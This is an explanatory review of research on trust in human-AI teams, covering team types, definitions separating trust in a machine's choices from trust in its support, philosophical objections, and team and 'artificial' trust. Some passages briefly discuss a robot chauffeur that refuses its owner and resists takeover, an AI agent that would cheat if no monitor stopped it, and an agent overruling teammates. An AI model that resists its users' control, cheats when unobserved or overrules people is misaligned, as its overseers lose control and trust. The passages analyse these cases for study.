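The word "teammate" covers very different jobs. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) used categories from the psychology of human teams to sort 54 experiments by how team members depended on each other, whether they could swap roles, who led and how information passed between them. Five types of team appeared in at least three experiments each, and the other 12 experiments fitted none of the five.

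| Type | Experiments | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI gives advice and one person makes the final decision | Identifying dog breeds in photographs |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs share the leadership and communicate freely | Photographing targets from a simulated aircraft |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | A person and an AI go back and forth, usually because neither can do the whole job, and one of them leads | Preparing meals in the video game *Overcooked* |
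| Paired equanimity | 4 | A person and an AI share the leadership and can swap roles | Scoring goals in *Rocket League*, a game of football with cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members share the leadership and can swap roles | Agreeing on answers to a quiz |

A person who trusts an AI assistant expects good advice, while someone who trusts an AI partner in *Rocket League* expects it to pass the ball and to defend when she attacks. Members of the two teams work in almost entirely different ways, and Hughes and Habli doubt that findings from one team will apply to the other. Yet researchers could report results from either team as findings about trust in AI teammates.

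The experiments also concentrate on AI advisers. The AI advised others in 32 of them and managed others in only two, while the humans managed others in 20 and advised others in four. No experiment deliberately set the members' views against each other, so nobody had to negotiate with an AI. Many findings about AI teammates are therefore about advisers that their partners can ignore, unlike an AI pilot that is flying a photographer's camera.

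Hughes and Habli ask whether 25 of the 54 experiments involved teams. A common definition requires members to have unique capabilities and to see the AI as more than a tool. The 18 experiments with AI assistants may not meet it because it is hard to say how the assistant is more than a tool, and the seven "equanimity" experiments may not because the members can do the same things. More of the 25 seem to meet the looser definition from Tielman and colleagues, which requires separate roles, some interdependence and a shared goal. For example, two *Rocket League* players could swap roles, but while one attacks and the other defends, they have separate roles and need each other. An assistant that labels a photograph usually doesn't depend on the person who reads the label, so most of the 18 still look doubtful.

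The review covered only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it will have missed many that use "human-autonomy team". One researcher did the sorting. Even so, a single list of questions could probably measure trust in all five types only if the questions were about something more general than any one role.

### A candidate definition

One way to be general is to define trust by what the partners need, whatever that happens to be. The following definition is a synthesis of the work above, and the field has not adopted it:

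**Trust in an autonomous teammate is the expectation that it will give its partners what they need from it to reach a shared goal, including help that nobody asked for.**

Like the candidate definition of trust in autonomy, this one describes an expectation about a particular machine, held by someone who has something at risk. The phrase "what they need from it" comes from Johnson and Bradshaw's attention to dependencies, and lets the content of the expectation vary by role. The photographer can have this expectation without seeing the pilot as a teammate or believing that it cares about her.

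The phrase "to reach a shared goal" limits what counts as letting a partner down. Suppose the photographer wants a second pass and the pilot refuses because it would run out of fuel. The refusal doesn't let her down, even though she wanted the pass, because a crash would not help the team. But she does need to hear about the refusal soon enough to get ready for the next target. The limit also rules out some unwelcome help. If the pilot took over the camera whenever she was slow, it would be giving her something she didn't need and might get in her way.

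The definition is less helpful when two partners need incompatible things, such as when another pass for the photographer would delay the navigator. A researcher would have to ask them separately how much they trust the pilot, because an average of their answers might not reflect either partner's trust.

### The case for two constructs

The argument that trust in autonomy and trust in an autonomous teammate are distinct has three premises:

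1. The two expectations differ in content.
2. Either can be high while the other is low.
3. A loss of one calls for a different repair from a loss of the other.

If all three are true, a researcher who merges the two into a single trust score will lose information that matters to the team.

The two constructs differ in content, so an observer needs different knowledge to judge the pilot on each. To judge its choice of route, the observer needs to know about the weather, the fuel and the airspace rules, but not who else is on the team. To judge how well it supports the photographer, the observer needs to know what the photographer is trying to do and what she already knows. A message about cloud ahead helps the photographer if she hasn't seen the cloud and distracts her if she has.

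Research on robots' stated intentions fits this. Lyons and colleagues describe a study in which people rated a robot higher in benevolence and integrity when it had a stated intent to sacrifice itself for others than when it had other social intentions. That intent concerns what the robot would do for someone else and is no evidence that it can find its way across a minefield.

Four hypothetical versions of one reconnaissance drone can show whether either expectation can hold without the other. Each version flies itself while a human photographer works the camera. The versions differ in how well they choose their route and how well they support the photographer.

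| | Supports the photographer well | Supports the photographer badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses its route well** | Goes round a storm and tells her which side the next target will be on | Goes round the storm but approaches the target from the other side without warning |
| **Chooses its route badly** | Flies into the storm and misses targets, but warns her about turbulence and slows down for each picture | Flies into the storm, misses targets and gives no warnings |

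Someone who has worked with all four drones could reasonably have different expectations of each. She might send the top-right drone to map a flood with an automatic camera, since nobody would need its warnings. She might be happy to work with the bottom-left drone as long as a human navigator chose the route. She could not express these preferences if she had only one kind of trust to give.

A single score could easily hide the difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 targets, and that the drone reaches 90 of them if it chooses its route well and 50 if it chooses badly. The photographer gets a usable picture of 90% of the targets they reach if the drone supports her well, and 50% if it doesn't. A drone that is good at both tasks brings back 81 pictures, one that is bad at both brings back 25, and one that is good at only one brings back 45, whichever task that is.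 A commander who based her trust on the number of pictures would therefore trust a drone that chooses routes badly as much as one that supports the photographer badly.

The problems with those two drones also need different fixes. After a run of bad routes, engineers might retrain the route planner, keep the drone from flying in storms or have a person approve each route. None of this would help a photographer who never knows which side the target will be on. She and the drone might need to practise together and settle when it should alert her. She might also need to change what she does, such as by signalling when she is changing a lens so that the drone can wait for her to finish.

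There is little evidence about whether people want different repairs in the two cases. The closest evidence comes from *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*, which reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once it had matured, unethical behaviour would probably lower their trust, and to restore that trust they would want to understand how the machine had processed the situation.

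The interviews support only half of the premise about repair, because they cover bad choices but not poor support. They also complicate the premise about content, because how much a bad choice damaged trust depended on the pilot's relationship with the machine, specifically on whether the pilot felt like its parent. If relationships affect trust in a machine's choices as well as trust in its support, the two expectations may be harder to separate in practice than the example of the four drones suggests.

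### Whether support is one more ability

A sceptic could accept everything about the four drones and still reject the conclusion, because the same premises would imply far too many kinds of trust. Landing and navigating differ in content, a drone can be good at one and bad at the other, and engineers repair them differently. Yet nobody thinks that trust in landing and trust in navigation are separate psychological constructs, because they are the same trust applied to two tasks. The sceptic sees no reason to treat warning the photographer differently, since it is another task that the drone can do well or badly.

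The candidate definition of trust in autonomy seems to support the sceptic. It refers to acceptable choices wherever a machine was left to decide its own action. If nobody told the drone when to warn the photographer, that decision was left to the drone, and staying silent was an unacceptable choice. Trust in an autonomous teammate would then be trust in autonomy with a few social tasks added. Johnson and Bradshaw's account adds a problem for anyone defending two constructs. If trust is specific to each dependency, a photographer may hold a dozen separate expectations about one pilot, and it is not obvious why they should form two groups.

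One reply is that support affects how the drone does all its tasks. It can land conveniently for the ground crew or leave them running across a field. When two routes are equally safe, it can choose with or without considering where the sun will be for the photographer. Johnson and Vera (2019) make a similar point about intelligence, arguing that standard lists of general abilities don't capture the knowledge and skill that people need to work in a team, even when the lists include social interaction. Most of the listed abilities also have a teaming side, because a person can apply them to her teammates as well as to herself and her surroundings.

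This explains why support is not listed as a task alongside landing, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's objection. Neatness also affects how a person does every task, yet few people would claim a special kind of trust in a colleague's neatness. If anything, Johnson and Vera's claim that teaming pervades general ability could suggest one broad competence to trust rather than two.

Expecting a machine to choose well and expecting it to support its partner overlap when the machine decides for itself how to help, but neither expectation contains the other. A drone on a solo mission makes many choices and has no partner, so someone can trust it to choose well without expecting any support from it. Someone can also count on a teammate for something it never chose. Suppose the drone's designers gave it a fixed rule to report its height every thirty seconds, and the photographer needs those reports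 to focus the camera. If she expects to get them, she has some trust in the drone as a teammate, even though it doesn't choose to send them. Trust in an autonomous teammate therefore can't be a special case of trust in autonomy, because it can include expecting support that doesn't depend on the machine's choices.

The two expectations also rest on different evidence. Someone who has watched the drone fly a thousand missions alone has good reason to trust its routes and landings, but almost no reason to trust it to notice when a partner is struggling, since it has never had one. If a new photographer with different habits joined the team, the drone's record on routes and landings would still be good evidence for her. Its record of helping her predecessor would be weaker evidence, because she may need different things.

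After this reply, the sceptic can still argue more modestly that expecting different things of someone doesn't necessarily mean trusting them in different ways. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, a manager can think that an employee is brilliant but unhelpful, and both beliefs affect a single willingness to depend on him. Trust in a drone could likewise be a single attitude based on both its choices and its support. The example of the four drones shows that researchers should ask about both, but it doesn't show whether a photographer who has considered both ends up with one kind of trust or two. Answering that depends partly on statistical tests of people's actual answers.

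The case for two constructs is also weaker for some roles than for others. The drone's job is to fly, and it can fly well without supporting its partner. For an AI that only gives advice, supporting its partner is the whole job. If it recommends the wrong label for a photograph, it has both made a bad choice and supported its partner badly. It might still give good advice too late or in a form its partner can't use, but the two expectations mostly overlap. An experiment with an AI assistant, the most common type in Hughes and Habli's review, could therefore easily find a single kind of trust even if people who work with an autonomous drone pilot have two.

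## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Both candidate definitions assume that people can trust machines, which many philosophers deny. On their view, a photographer can rely on an autonomous pilot, but if she says she trusts it, she is either using the word loosely or making a mistake.

Their argument starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). For Baier, trusting people means relying on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone poisons the food in a local shop, people may have to keep shopping there, and they may count on the new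 security guards to frighten off poisoners without trusting their fellow shoppers.

Researchers who study human-autonomy teams use "reliance" to mean a behaviour, but philosophers usually mean something closer to a plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* quotes Richard Holton's view that relying on an event means planning around the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do even if she has doubts. Most philosophers think trust is reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what else it requires.

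The case against trusting machines is that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed. Only a party with motives, or with moral responsibility for its actions, can betray anyone, and machines have neither. On this view, people only rely on machines, and any real trust is in the people behind them.

### The argument applied to AI

The European Commission's expert group on AI said that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) rejected this after comparing three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction that the trustee will do something, whatever its reasons. On the affective account, the trustor also expects the trustee to act out of goodwill towards her. On the normative account, she expects it to do what it ought to do, and can blame it if it doesn't.

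| What trust requires | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Can AI meet the requirement, according to Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the trustee will do the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belief that the trustee is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulnerability to what the trustee does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of betrayal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
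| A particular motive | No | Goodwill towards the trustor | Commitment to the relationship | No |

AI meets every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan thinks this account describes reliance rather than trust. One of Ryan's examples is a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. The women can predict his behaviour, so on the rational account they could trust him. If they knew why he behaved well, they would probably say they only relied on him.

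On the other two accounts, Ryan argues that AI has no feelings, so it can't be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. Ryan also argues that the people who build and use AI are responsible for the harm it does, and that calling it trustworthy would help them avoid that responsibility. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and said that companies would use the idea to make themselves look ethical. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also argues that doctors and patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it.

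Ryan wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Current AI agents are much more general, but the argument concerns feelings and responsibility, and a wider range of skills doesn't by itself give a system either one.

Autonomy may make more difference. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's thought experiment, in which a robot chauffeur refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital and resists its owner's attempts to take control. Tavani feels let down but thinks it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do otherwise. An autonomous pilot has more freedom, since nobody specified its choices in advance. Ryan would reply that only a full moral agent can betray anyone, and that choosing a route doesn't make a program one.

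If Ryan is right, both candidate definitions describe reliance, because they define trust as an expectation about what a machine will do and don't mention goodwill or blame. But they would still describe different expectations, since the photographer may expect the pilot to choose a good route without expecting it to warn her about cloud. The objection therefore affects what researchers should call the two constructs more than whether there are two.

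### Trust without betrayal

Some philosophers deny that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "risk-assessment views", we trust people when we think the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. A photographer can trust a pilot program in this sense even though it can't betray her. But she could also trust the sexist employer in this sense, and critics complain that proponents of these views don't try to distinguish trust from mere reliance.

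Another possible exception is "therapeutic trust". Parents may lend their teenage son the car hoping their trust will teach him responsibility, even though they think he may well misuse it. If he does, he arguably disappoints them without betraying them. The US Air Force pilots who compared themselves to the parents of an immature machine teammate had a similar attitude. But parents hope their son will respond to their trust, whereas a machine that learns from its missions would learn just as much from a reluctant crew.

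Baier's emphasis on goodwill has critics too. We seem to trust strangers without assuming they feel goodwill towards us. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but doesn't trust her. If goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, a machine's lack of it doesn't settle whether people can trust the machine.

In *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, the philosopher Edward Hinchman points out that someone can also betray trust without disappointing it. If a friend does what you trusted her to do, but only because someone forced her, she has betrayed your trust even though you got what you wanted. Similarly, suppose an AI agent completes a task honestly only because a monitoring program would have stopped it from cheating. Its user gets the result she wanted, but if she finds out why, she has good reason to trust the agent less. The candidate definition of trust in autonomy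 can explain this without implying that the agent betrayed her. The user expected the agent to choose acceptably when it had the choice, and the monitor had taken that choice away.

### Commitments and contracts

Katherine Hawley distinguished trust from reliance by commitment instead of goodwill. In Kelsall's account of her view, one person trusts another to do something only if she believes the other has a commitment to do it and relies on the other to keep that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but she can't complain of betrayal when there are none, because nobody promised her any.

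This account fits trust in a teammate better than trust in autonomy. If the pilot confirms that it will warn the photographer about cloud, it has at least appeared to make a commitment. The warehouse cart has made no promise about where it will put the heavy boxes, so a picker who expects it to choose sensibly is more like the colleague hoping for leftovers. If Hawley is right, the candidate definition of trust in a teammate needs to say that the trustor believes the machine has taken on the job, and much of what the definition of trust in autonomy covers would be reliance rather than trust.

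A program probably can't commit itself to anything. But Hawley's condition is that the trustor believes there is a commitment, so a photographer who takes the pilot's confirmation as one can trust the pilot even if she is mistaken. Kelsall keeps the commitment condition but argues that trust doesn't require reliance. That would fit the operator who trusts a pump controller she never switches on.

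Contractual trust, which Tielman and colleagues describe, requires less of the machine. The trustor believes the trustee will keep to a specific contract, such as a list of safety and privacy requirements. If the trustee is an AI system, the obligation falls on its developer, so there is someone to hold responsible, as Ryan requires. However, a contract that listed everything a cart should do would leave it no autonomy to trust. The contract would have to set standards instead, such as keeping the fire exits clear, but a standard like "choose acceptably" may be too vague to enforce.

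### Trusting something that doesn't deserve it

Psychologists can answer the philosophers more directly by saying that they study an attitude, and people can have an attitude towards something that doesn't merit it, just as a child can really be afraid of ghosts. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh similarly argues that people can have "quasi-trust" in machines because machines seem like social beings. Ryan calls this misplaced trust and worries that it will mislead people about what AI can do. But research on how readily people treat computers socially suggests that such trust may be common, and psychologists can study it whether or not it is misplaced.

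This reply isn't enough for researchers who also want to know how much trust is appropriate. If trustworthiness requires goodwill, and machines have none, the right amount of trust in any machine is zero, which leaves nothing to calibrate. The candidate definitions avoid this problem because an observer who knows nothing about a machine's motives can still check whether it chose acceptably and gave its partners what they needed.

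The drawback is that both definitions leave out what Baier thought distinguished trust from reliance. Suppose the pilot doesn't warn the photographer about cloud, and she resents this because she feels it owed her a warning. Her resentment suggests that she had done more than predict the pilot's behavior, and neither definition describes what else she had done. To capture this, researchers would have to ask people whether they felt betrayed as well as whether their expectations were met.

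### The people behind the machine

Ryan accepts that people can trust the organisations behind AI. For example, eBay's users rely on its algorithms to show them related products, but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Buechner and Tavani argued that people can trust a whole network of humans and artificial agents. They compared this to a passenger who gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline instead of any particular employee. Ryan thinks this example undermines their argument, because the passenger trusted the airline as an organisation and not its individual parts, human or artificial.

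But someone who trusts the developer still needs to judge the machine itself. A pilot's developer may be honest and careful and still not know what the pilot will do in a kind of storm it hasn't been tested in. Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. Ryan disagrees, and says a carmaker is still responsible if a fault in its self-driving system causes a crash. Even if Ryan is right about responsibility, the photographer needs to know what the pilot is likely to do, and the developer's good character is only part of the evidence for that.

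She may also trust or distrust the manager who put the pilot on her team. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (Greenberg and Marble, 2023) distinguishes trustworthy AI from trustworthy use of AI, and reports that five of the nine principles in a 2020 US executive order on trustworthy AI were about how government agencies should use it. A manager might send a well-designed pilot on missions that nobody had tested it for. A manager might also use the pilot's records to discipline the photographer, who might then stop telling the pilot about her mistakes. A researcher who looked only at how she treated the pilot could mistake her loss of trust in the manager for a loss of trust in the pilot.

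Researchers could separate these kinds of trust by asking about the pilot, the developer and the manager in turn. They could also vary one at a time, for example by telling some photographers that a less reputable company had built the same pilot. If those photographers rated the pilot lower even though it flew the same way, their ratings would partly reflect their opinion of the company. The lower ratings might still be reasonable, because a developer's reputation is evidence about how its machine will behave in untested situations. Both candidate definitions name the machine as the trustee, so they treat trust in the developer or manager as a possible reason for trusting the machine, not as part of that trust.

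### Objections to the word "teammate"

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them. Nass's earlier research had shown that people readily respond socially to computers, but he evidently didn't think this was enough to make a machine a teammate.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate metaphor. *Humans and cyber-physical systems as teammates?* (Bocklisch and Huchler, 2023) explains that he prefers to think of AI as a "supertool" or "tele-bot" (a machine that someone operates remotely) rather than a "teammate" or "intelligent agent", because supertools and tele-bots keep people in control.

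Greenberg and Marble think people and machines differ in kind. People recognise each other as persons, which machines can't do. People can also be harmed, while a machine has nothing to lose, so its human partners have little reason to expect it to understand their values. Still, Greenberg and Marble don't want to ban words like "trust" and "teammate" from research on machines, because they doubt a ban would work. They also think machines will remain tools if designers ignore the social side of teamwork.

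Researchers who defend the word can point to evidence that treating a machine as a teammate changes how people work with it. Greenberg and Marble describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants were paired with a human or an autonomous system and either collaborated with that partner or directed it like a tool. Participants sent more messages about the task when collaborating, and they sent as many to the machine as to the human. But they sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to humans.

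Another reply is that a teammate doesn't have to be a person, at least under the looser definition of a human-AI team. Similarly, Bocklisch and Huchler find the idea of human-machine teaming useful in manufacturing, but think that mutual trust and benevolence don't apply to factory machines.

One of Bocklisch and Huchler's examples is a three-year study of a robot that wired control cabinets. Its designers first tried to automate the whole job by making the robot copy the way people worked. The system became too complex, and workers had to wait and step in when it made mistakes. The designers then settled for a "supertool" workplace, in which the robot complemented the workers' skills. They see this as a lesson about good teamwork, though Shneiderman could just as well take it as evidence for designing good tools.

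The candidate definition of trust in an autonomous teammate could work without the word "teammate", because it concerns what people need from a machine they depend on to reach a shared goal, and a supertool can also fail to meet those needs. Shneiderman's view would affect the part about unrequested help more, since a machine that waits for instructions won't offer any.

### The proposal to stop studying trust

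Some researchers want to stop using trust as a central concept in human factors, the study of how people work with technology. But the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's main US organisation, told the government in its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) that successful AI adoption depends heavily on gaining users' trust. Matthew Bolton criticised this emphasis on trust in *Trust Is Not a Virtue*.

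Greenberg and Marble propose replacing trust calibration with "reliance calibration", which would compare how reliable people think a machine is with how reliable it has proved. Like Dreslin and Baweja, they think machines have no benevolence or integrity of their own, which leaves little to trust except reliable performance.

Greenberg and Marble also doubt that researchers are measuring trust as they define it. One review of research on trust in AI began with the definition from Mayer and colleagues, in which trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable whether or not they can control the other party. It then reported that people trusted a robot more when they controlled it. Greenberg and Marble ask what such an experiment measures if wanting control means refusing to be vulnerable.

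An unsigned web page, *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, makes a more practical argument. Its author, who designed experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, accepts that trust in automation exists but thinks it explains little about how well people and machines perform together, because people's stated trust in a machine doesn't determine how much they use it. The author also says that nobody can measure trust in real time, and suggests studying people's decisions instead.

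The laboratory tested this approach with a simulated driving task. An algorithm predicted whether a driver would use an automated driving assistant and showed a signal if the predicted decision wasn't the best one. When drivers followed the signal, performance improved and workload fell. The page gives no figures, and the method still depends partly on trust, because it helps only if drivers are willing to follow the signal.

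Research on AI advice supports some of this criticism. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because they could use it in private without anyone judging them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) argues that researchers should measure reliance separately from trust. A person's general impression of an AI system doesn't show whether she accepted its correct advice and rejected its mistakes.

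Defenders of trust research can accept that trust predicts use poorly, since it can still be one of several causes of use. Slides published by the National Academies in 2021 advise researchers not to use trust as a proxy for dependence.

Trust may also predict some decisions better than others. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people's general propensity to trust doesn't predict their reliance on AI. It proposes testing whether the trust people report after one decision is related to whether they accept the AI's next recommendation.

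A longer-running dispute concerns measurement. Critics had dismissed trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you) as folk concepts that nobody could disprove. In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that researchers can measure all three using behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance.

Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite that reply in a newer defence of the field, but their strongest evidence is about situation awareness. They describe an analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of those with objective measures found that situation awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. They give no such figure for trust, so their defence does little to answer the critics of trust.

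Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, thinks Lee and See's definition of trust is sound and the difficulty is measuring trust usefully in different situations. Chiou would keep a narrow concept of trust for operators deciding whether to rely on a machine or comply with its advice. A broader concept, which Chiou and Lee introduced in *Trusting Automation*, would cover machines with more autonomy, for which shared values and mutual dependence matter more.

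Reliance calibration would work for some of the expectations in the two candidate definitions. Researchers could count how often a drone gave its photographer thirty seconds' warning and compare the count with her estimate. Reliance calibration would be harder to use for trust in autonomy, because someone would first have to decide which of the drone's choices were acceptable. A single reliability score also would not distinguish a drone that chooses bad routes from one that gives no warnings. Researchers who stopped using the word "trust" would still have to specify what they expected a machine to do reliably, and for whom.

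## Trust in a whole team that has machine members

Suppose an autonomous drone pilot flies to the wrong building one time in ten, and the photographer catches nine out of ten of these mistakes before taking a picture. The team photographs the wrong building for only one target in a hundred. A navigator who knows this can trust the team with an important mission even though she doubts the pilot. Conversely, she might think highly of the pilot and the photographer but distrust the team because they keep misreading each other's messages. The candidate definitions of trust in autonomy and trust in an autonomous teammate each cover trust in a single machine, so neither describes her trust in the team.

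### Who trusts, and whom

Organisational psychologists use "team trust" to mean a belief or state that the members of a team share. Tielman and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2012 review by Fulmer and Gelfand, describe it as a shared belief among human members that they can rely on each other to fulfil their roles and to act dependably, honestly and cooperatively. In a 2018 review, Costa and colleagues included confidence in teammates' intentions as well as their competence. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, use Feitosa and colleagues' 2020 definition of team trust as an "emergent and dynamic shared state" in which members believe in each other's competence and are willing to be vulnerable beyond the task itself. "Emergent" means that it grows out of how members deal with each other.

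Fulmer and Gelfand classified claims of trust by the level at which people hold that trust and by whom they trust, which gives four possibilities.

| | Trust in one teammate | Trust in the team |
|---|---|---|
| **One person holds it** | The navigator trusts the pilot | The navigator trusts the drone team |
| **The team holds it** | The navigator and the photographer share a high opinion of the pilot | The members share a belief that they can rely on each other |

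Only the bottom-right case is team trust as organisational psychologists define it. Someone who says "we trust one another" is making a claim about everybody in the team and may be wrong, whereas someone who says "I trust the team" is describing only their own state of mind. The bottom-left case matters too. Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush (2023), in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, expect a team with little shared trust in its AI member to collectively reject that member's advice.

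Research on human-AI teams has seldom distinguished these cases. In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) searched psychology and computer science databases and found 186 articles, only four of which dealt with mutual trust or team trust. Two of the four were experiments. The 2019 drone experiment by McNeese and colleagues measured one person's trust in another team member, and the other experiment measured one person's trust in the team. Neither measured a belief that the members shared.

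### A shared belief with a machine among the members

If the drone team's pilot is a program, it is unclear whether all three members can share a belief. The pilot may store a number for the photographer's reliability, but psychologists and programmers could disagree about whether that number is a belief. In one common approach to designing software agents, programmers call any information an agent holds about the world its "beliefs". A programmer and a psychologist could therefore both say that the pilot believes the photographer is reliable and mean different things.

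The definition from Feitosa and colleagues raises a further difficulty because it requires team members to be willing to be vulnerable beyond the task. The photographer, for example, might admit to her teammates that she is worried about her job. A program acting as pilot has nothing obviously comparable to put at risk.

Even if the pilot has beliefs, it may not share them with the others in the relevant sense. Tielman and colleagues imagine a human and an AI agent judging a new team member from the same newspaper article. The two might reach the same verdict, but the human would compare the newcomer with people she has known, while the agent would draw on very different knowledge. Researchers have no method for comparing or combining the two judgements.

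One way around these problems is to define team trust as a belief that only the human members hold and share, about a team that includes a machine. Psychologists can measure this belief with their existing questionnaires, but the definition gives up the idea that all the members trust each other. The alternative is to find something in the machine that can function as trust.

### Artificial trust

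Azevedo-Sa and colleagues introduced the term "artificial trust" in 2021 for an artificial agent's trust, and called a human's trust "natural trust". Tielman and colleagues explain that artificial trust could be a variable inside the agent that it updates as it learns about a trustee and uses when deciding whether to rely on them.

For example, suppose the pilot needs someone to check a doubtful map reference. According to its records, the photographer answered 18 of its last 20 requests in time and the navigator answered 12 of 20. If it uses these proportions as its estimates, it trusts the photographer at 90% and the navigator at 60%, so it asks the photographer. An agent might sensibly prefer an idle teammate nearby to a busy one far away, so such an estimate needn't be a judgement of anyone's character.

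Ulfert and colleagues list three sources for an agent's estimates: its direct experience with a teammate, recommendations from particular members, and the teammate's reputation in the team. A pilot that has just joined would have to rely on the last two.

These estimates can mislead. The navigator may have answered late because her displays had failed, but a simple count would treat this as unreliability. The agent also can't see some of the work, and it may not learn until much later whether a message was true. Integrity and benevolence are even harder to estimate, because a single action seldom reveals either. *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) explores which cues an agent could use.

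The pilot's estimates are also hard to check, because there is no agreed measure of how trustworthy the navigator is. Researchers could instead test whether the team does better when the pilot uses the estimates. But the team might do better for other reasons, so an improvement would not prove that the 60% estimate was right.

Some researchers reject the term "artificial trust" because they think only humans can trust. They would prefer developers to speak of an agent's "expectations" or a person's "reliability". Tielman and colleagues reply that the word "artificial" makes clear that the mechanism is inspired by human trust and may differ from it.

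There are practical objections too. People may not want a machine to classify them as untrustworthy, and a machine that distrusts its teammates might ignore or overrule them when it shouldn't. Tielman and colleagues suggest that agents might err on the side of trusting humans too much, especially when a decision is morally sensitive. Avoiding the word "trust" would not remove these worries, since a pilot that records an "expected response rate" of 60% will still bypass the navigator. It is also unclear whether the pilot should tell her about the estimate. She may have a right to know, but hearing "I don't trust you" could damage their working relationship.

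### Putting human and artificial trust together

Ulfert and colleagues propose a framework in which both humans and AI agents trust and are trusted. Each member can trust an individual teammate, a pair of members (a "dyad") or the whole team. Trust in any of these consists of a belief about its trustworthiness, in terms of ability, integrity and benevolence, and a belief about the trust relationship with it.

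Team trust in this framework consists of every member's beliefs about the team's trustworthiness and about its trust relationships. Members' trust in individuals and pairs, including pairs they don't belong to, also affects team trust. For example, if the pilot estimates that the navigator and the photographer don't trust each other, it could send its cloud warnings to both, in case one would ignore a warning relayed by the other.

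The number of beliefs grows quickly. Ulfert and colleagues give the example of a team of two humans and two AI agents. Each member can judge three teammates, six pairs and the team, which makes 40 judgements and 80 beliefs across the team. Researchers couldn't ask people that many questions during a mission, but the framework helps locate problems, such as a doctor who won't rely on an AI teammate that a nurse relies on every day.

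The account of trust as two beliefs is nearly circular. One of the beliefs can be "I trust the human team member", so trust would consist partly of believing that one trusts. The second belief would add more if it were about whether the teammate trusts back. Ulfert-Blank, Georganta and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Piecing Together the Puzzle*, arguing that teammates need to perceive that others trust them.

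The framework also lacks a method for combining the beliefs. People usually report trust as an average of ratings, while an agent may express it as a percentage. Ulfert and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to compare the two or how much weight to give each. They describe only how trust first forms, and they offer their claims as propositions for others to test. Their framework includes both human and artificial trust, but they have not yet shown that the two combine into one shared state.

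### Six relations and one average

An example of a small team, with all numbers invented, illustrates what a single score can hide. The team consists of a navigator, a photographer and an autonomous pilot, so there are six directed relations of trust between individuals. The people rate their trust from 1 to 5, where 1 means active distrust. The pilot estimates that each person is 75% reliable, which converts to 4 if 0% counts as 1 and 100% as 5.

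| Who trusts whom | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator trusts photographer | 5 | 4 |
| Navigator trusts pilot | 5 | 4 |
| Photographer trusts navigator | 5 | 4 |
| Photographer trusts pilot | 1 | 4 |
| Pilot trusts navigator | 4 | 4 |
| Pilot trusts photographer | 4 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4** | **4** |

The teams get the same score, although the photographer in Team A distrusts the pilot and may ignore its warnings. Leaving out the pilot's estimates doesn't help, because the four human ratings also average 4 in both teams. A researcher could average only the two people's trust in the pilot, but this gives 3 for Team A, which suggests mild indifference when neither person feels that way.

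Nols and colleagues recommend looking at the spread of members' trust as well as its average. The standard deviation of the six scores is about 1.4 in Team A and zero in Team B, so a researcher would see that something was wrong in Team A, but not what. If the photographer trusted the pilot at 5 and the navigator at 1, the average and the standard deviation would stay the same, but the team would need a conversation between two people instead of a better pilot.

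Some researchers go further and say that a team-level quantity is meaningful only if members agree enough. On their view, Team A has no team trust, and its score of 4 is meaningless. Nols and colleagues think disagreement can even be useful in a team with psychological safety, where people feel able to speak up without embarrassment or punishment. The photographer could then explain why she distrusts the pilot, and she might be right. They had evidence from human teams that psychological safety makes conflict less harmful, but had not tested the idea in teams with an AI member.

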